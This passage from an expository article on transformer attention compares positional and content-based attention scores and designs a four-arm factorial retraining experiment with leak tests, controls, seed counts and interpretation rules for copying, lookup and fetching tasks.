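Urrutia and colleagues explain the difference using simplified heads with a single rotary plane. A positional head has to distinguish n positions by their angles on one circle, and the angles get closer together as n grows. The correct position's score can exceed the next-highest score by at most 2π²/n², which is 0.077 for 16 positions and 0.002 for 100. A symbolic head has to distinguish letters, and the number of letters doesn't grow with the input. With eight letters and the slow rotation found in their trained model, the corresponding limit at 100 positions is still 0.13.

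GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed a similar difference on one-step versions of the tasks, without step-by-step reasoning. At a length of 100, each answered fewer than 10% of the number questions correctly and more than 65% of the letter questions. This fits the explanation, but the evidence comes only from the models' answers, which other mechanisms could also produce.

Finding positional heads in an unrestricted model also doesn't show that the model could work without content-based scores. The heads in the number task count as positional even though how far back they attend depends on the number at the current token, and a position-only head can't use that number to set its attention scores.

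## How should an experiment that restricts attention scores be designed?

Most of the experiments described so far compare one restricted model with one ordinary model. This measures what a model loses without one signal, but not whether the remaining signal compensates for the missing one. Kitaev and Klein switched off content scores and position scores separately in a trained parser, but not both at once. A fuller experiment would train four models from scratch, one with both kinds of score, one with only content scores, one with only position scores, and one with neither.

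### Four arms

In every layer of every model, or arm, the attention score is

sᵢⱼ = p · positionᵢⱼ + c · contentᵢⱼ

where p and c are each fixed at 1 or 0 throughout training. The position term comes from unchanging encodings and the content term from the original token embeddings. The value path is the same in all four arms and contains no positional encodings.

| | Position on | Position off |
|---|---|---|
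| **Content on** | Factored | Content-only |
| **Content off** | Position-only | Uniform |

With both the position and content terms off, every score is 0, so each position gives equal weight to all the tokens it can see. The model can still learn its value matrices and MLPs, and its accuracy is the baseline for a model whose attention can only average.

The arm with both terms is factored to exclude the cross terms found in an unrestricted model. A position-only model lacks both the content–content term and the cross terms, so comparing it with an unrestricted model would not separate their effects. An unrestricted model is still worth training as a fifth arm, since comparing it with the factored arm shows what the cross terms add.

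### Two losses and an interaction

Three numbers summarize the four accuracies:

- loss from removing position = factored − content-only
- loss from removing content = factored − position-only
- interaction = factored − position-only − content-only + uniform

*CONCORD-Rec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, uses the same interaction formula for two parts of its model and trains every combination separately with the same budget.

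Here are two sets of invented accuracies, in percent.

| | Factored | Position-only | Content-only | Uniform | Loss without position | Loss without content | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task X | 96 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 56 | 26 | +16 |
| Task Y | 95 | 93 | 92 | 20 | 3 | 2 | −70 |

On task X, adding content scores gains 26 points when position scores are present but only 10 when they are absent. The difference of 16 points is the interaction, and it means the two signals together add more than the sum of their separate gains. On task Y, the model does badly with neither signal but almost as well with either one as with both. Someone who looked only at the tiny losses from removing each signal separately might conclude that attention scores hardly matter. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which removes input features and retrains, similarly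 cautions that accuracy might not fall until a whole group of features is gone.

The interaction depends on the uniform arm, which is easy to leave out. If that arm had scored 14 on task X instead of 30, the two losses would be equal and the interaction would be zero. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns that changing one factor at a time can't detect interactions, and *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) gives the same reason for testing components in combination.

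The interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose accuracy is 99% with both signals, 90% with either one alone and 60% with neither. In percentage points the interaction is −21, which suggests that the signals overlap. But adding content to a model with neither signal cuts the error rate from 40% to 10%, a factor of four, while adding it to a model with position cuts the error rate from 10% to 1%, a factor of ten. By that measure the signals reinforce each other. The interaction's sign is a poor basis for a conclusion if it changes with the scale, so it is best to choose the scale before seeing the results.

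### Predictions for three tasks

The tasks use 100 list positions followed by a final position, where the model gives its answer.

- **Copying:** return the last token in the list.
- **Lookup:** each list position holds a key and its value, and the final position holds a key. Return its value.
- **Fetching:** the list holds 100 different symbols out of a possible 256, and the final position names one of them. Return the symbol three places before it.

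Using a causal mask and using no mask both cause problems. With a causal mask, position can leak into the content-only and uniform arms. Without a mask, every list position can attend to the query, so even the uniform arm can do the broadcast lookup described earlier. Its value matrix passes on only the query, and uniform attention gives each pair 1/101 of it, which the MLP can scale up.

A custom attention mask can let list positions attend to one another in both directions and let the final position attend to the whole list, while preventing any position from attending to the final one. All list positions then have access to the same tokens, so the mask doesn't reveal the list's order, and none of them has access to the query.

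The predictions assume this mask and two layers. Each layer has two heads, and each head delivers 8 numbers of 16 bits, so the final position receives at most 2 × 2 × 8 × 16 = 512 bits about the list.

| Task | Factored | Position-only | Content-only | Uniform | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | About zero |
| Lookup | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | About zero |
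| Fetching | Succeeds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Large and positive |

Copying takes one positional head. The content-only and uniform arms fail at any width, because shuffling the list leaves their answer unchanged.

One content head is enough for lookup. The other two arms can't reach perfect accuracy, because 100 values of 8 bits each take up 800 bits, which exceeds the 512-bit limit derived earlier for position-only lookup under a causal mask. They could still partly succeed, since 512 bits could hold 64 of the values.

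The fetching task requires attention by position and then by content. In the first layer, a positional head copies the symbol from three places back into each position. In the second, a content head finds the symbol named in the query and reads the copy stored at its position. The content-only arm fails again because it cannot detect order. The position-only arm would need about 770 bits to answer every possible query.

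These predictions are about what the models can express, and trained models may do worse. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that several models that had both signals scored below 30% on the harder version of fetching, in which the shift varies by up to 15 places in either direction. It therefore makes sense to train the factored arm first, because if it can't learn the task, results from the other three arms won't be very informative.

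When keys repeat, lookup can require a single head to use both content and position. In 2025, Urrutia and colleagues studied one-layer models that had to return the value attached to the latest occurrence of a key. They proved that a simple head can't do this if it acts purely positionally or purely symbolically. In their trained models, a head with a single rotation speed failed, while one with an unrotated plane and a slowly rotating plane succeeded. A factored head could add a large score for a matching key to a small score for recency. The match score must exceed the largest possible difference in recency scores, or a recent wrong key will score higher than an older matching one.

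### Testing for leaks

A coding mistake can make scores in the position-only arm depend on content. Experimenters can check for this by running the model on two inputs of the same length that have different tokens at every position. The attention weights should be identical in every head of every layer, apart from rounding errors.

The largest difference between two weights is the right measure here. The positional score from Urrutia and colleagues uses cosine similarity, which suits unrestricted models but is barely affected by small leaks. If the weights on two blocks of text change from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.3, the similarity is still 0.98.

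An experiment can test the content-only arm by shuffling the input tokens and checking that each pair of tokens keeps the same attention weight. If Π is the permutation matrix for the shuffle, the weights A should become ΠAΠᵀ. Under a causal mask, shuffling also changes which tokens are visible to each other, so the comparison has to use the scores before masking.

Both tests should be run after training, because an untrained model can pass them by accident. In the training runs that Urrutia and colleagues followed in 2026, heads began with high positional and high symbolic scores because their random weights spread attention almost evenly. A trained head that still passes both tests has uniform attention, so it has not learned to select anything, but this is not a leak.

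The last test checks for position information in the content stream, the running vectors that feed the values and MLPs. A small classifier, or probe, is trained to predict a token's position from its vector at each layer. In the content-only and uniform arms, with random tokens and the mask above, the probe should do no better than chance, which is 1% for 100 positions.

The probe should be tested on tokens it wasn't trained on, because otherwise it may succeed by memorizing which tokens occur where. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, trained their probe on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested it on the digits 0 to 4. They also measured how often the nearer of two earlier positions had the more similar vector. In untrained models with a causal mask, this figure rose from about 0.5 (chance) to at least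 0.97 after one layer. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) also recovered absolute positions from trained models with causal masks.

If the probe succeeds, the attention scores still depend only on content, because they come from the original embeddings. But the MLPs have access to position, so good accuracy would not show that the model used only content.

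### Controls

| Control | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Matched parameters and compute | Crediting a signal with the effect of a bigger model or longer training |
| A separate hyperparameter search for each arm | Blaming a restriction for badly chosen settings |
| A depth sweep | Mistaking too few layers for a missing signal |
| Several seeds | Mistaking luck for an effect |
| Out-of-distribution tests | Mistaking a shortcut for the general rule |
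| Test-time ablation of the unrestricted model beside the retrained one | Confusing what one model uses with what the task needs |

Matching parameter counts can complicate the comparison. In a layer of width 512, the query and key matrices of the content term contain 524,288 numbers. Removing them and widening the MLP from 2,048 to 2,560 hidden units keeps the total the same. But a wider MLP may be better at making up for the missing scores, so it is worth running the experiment both with and without the widening. Kitaev and Klein used a sparsity control to deal with the same problem in their parser. Compute needs a similar decision, because position-only weights are the same for every input and a program can calculate them once and reuse them. With equal training time, the position-only arm would get more steps.

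Gopalakrishnan and colleagues trained their models with the same settings, including a learning rate of 0.0002. That keeps the comparison simple, but rotary encoding might have done better with other settings. Dong and colleagues searched for settings separately for each model and task. An experiment should give each arm the same number of search trials, choose the best settings on validation data, and then retrain with those settings on new seeds, because the best result from many trials is partly luck.

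The depth sweep might cover one, two, four and eight layers. On the fetching task, a narrow one-layer arm will probably do poorly. The experiment should also vary the size of the task, because when Dong and colleagues increased the number of key-value pairs, the accuracy of their static model, MixiT, fell quickly, while Frozen-QK stayed accurate with more pairs.

Krishnamachari suggests using at least 10 seeds, and preferably 30. Each trained model counts as one observation, however many test questions are used. Results from three seeds can be very uncertain. On the indexing task of Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, ALiBi on half the heads averaged 27.35% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 10.77. If the results are roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 1% to 54%. The whole interval is far below PoPE's 94.82%, but it is wide enough to make the ranking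 of the weaker methods uncertain.

Estimating the interaction as precisely as the losses takes more seeds because the interaction combines four noisy averages instead of two. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points and each arm has 10 independent seeds, the standard error is 1.8 points for a loss and 2.5 for the interaction. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 1.8 points would take 20 seeds per arm.

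Out-of-distribution tests should change one thing at a time. Every symbol should appear in training both as an input and as an answer, unlike the new letters in the k-hop test. For fetching, certain symbols could appear only in the first half of the training lists, then in the second half of the test lists.

### Retraining and test-time ablation

Published guidance supports the earlier distinction between retraining and test-time ablation. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) treats them as answering different questions. The 2018 benchmark paper retrains to rule out performance drops caused by unfamiliar inputs, but notes the drawback that the new model is no longer the one under study.

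The experiment needs to both retrain a model with restricted scores and restrict the scores of a trained, unrestricted model. An unrestricted model may have no separate content term to remove, but one can replace each head's attention weights with their average over many inputs of the same length, so that the weights can't respond to content. If accuracy then drops sharply while the model retrained with position-only scores does well, the unrestricted model had learned to depend on content-based scores that the task didn't require.

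### What each result permits

A claim that two arms do equally well needs a margin, the largest difference that would still count as equal. Krishnamachari recommends declaring the margin before the experiment, then checking that the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within it. With a margin of 1 point, an interval from −0.6 to +0.4 supports equality. An interval from −3 to +2 is inconclusive, even though it includes zero.

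In the table below, "matches" means equal within such a margin, and the factored arm has learned the task. The sentences distinguish the four claims about sufficiency, necessity, learnability and use.

| Result | Strongest sentence it permits |
|---|---|
| Position-only matches factored, and uniform fails | Models of this design can learn the task without content-based scores. |
| Position-only and content-only both match factored, and uniform fails | Either signal is enough, so the task alone doesn't determine which one an unrestricted model uses. |
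| Only factored succeeds | With this design and training data, models learned the task only when their scores had both signals. |
| Uniform matches factored | At this depth and width, the task doesn't require selective attention. |
| Position-only fails, and a proof covers every setting of its weights | No position-only model of this design and size can do the task. |
| Position-only succeeds, but the unrestricted model fails with averaged weights | The task doesn't require content-based scores, but this unrestricted model relied on them. |
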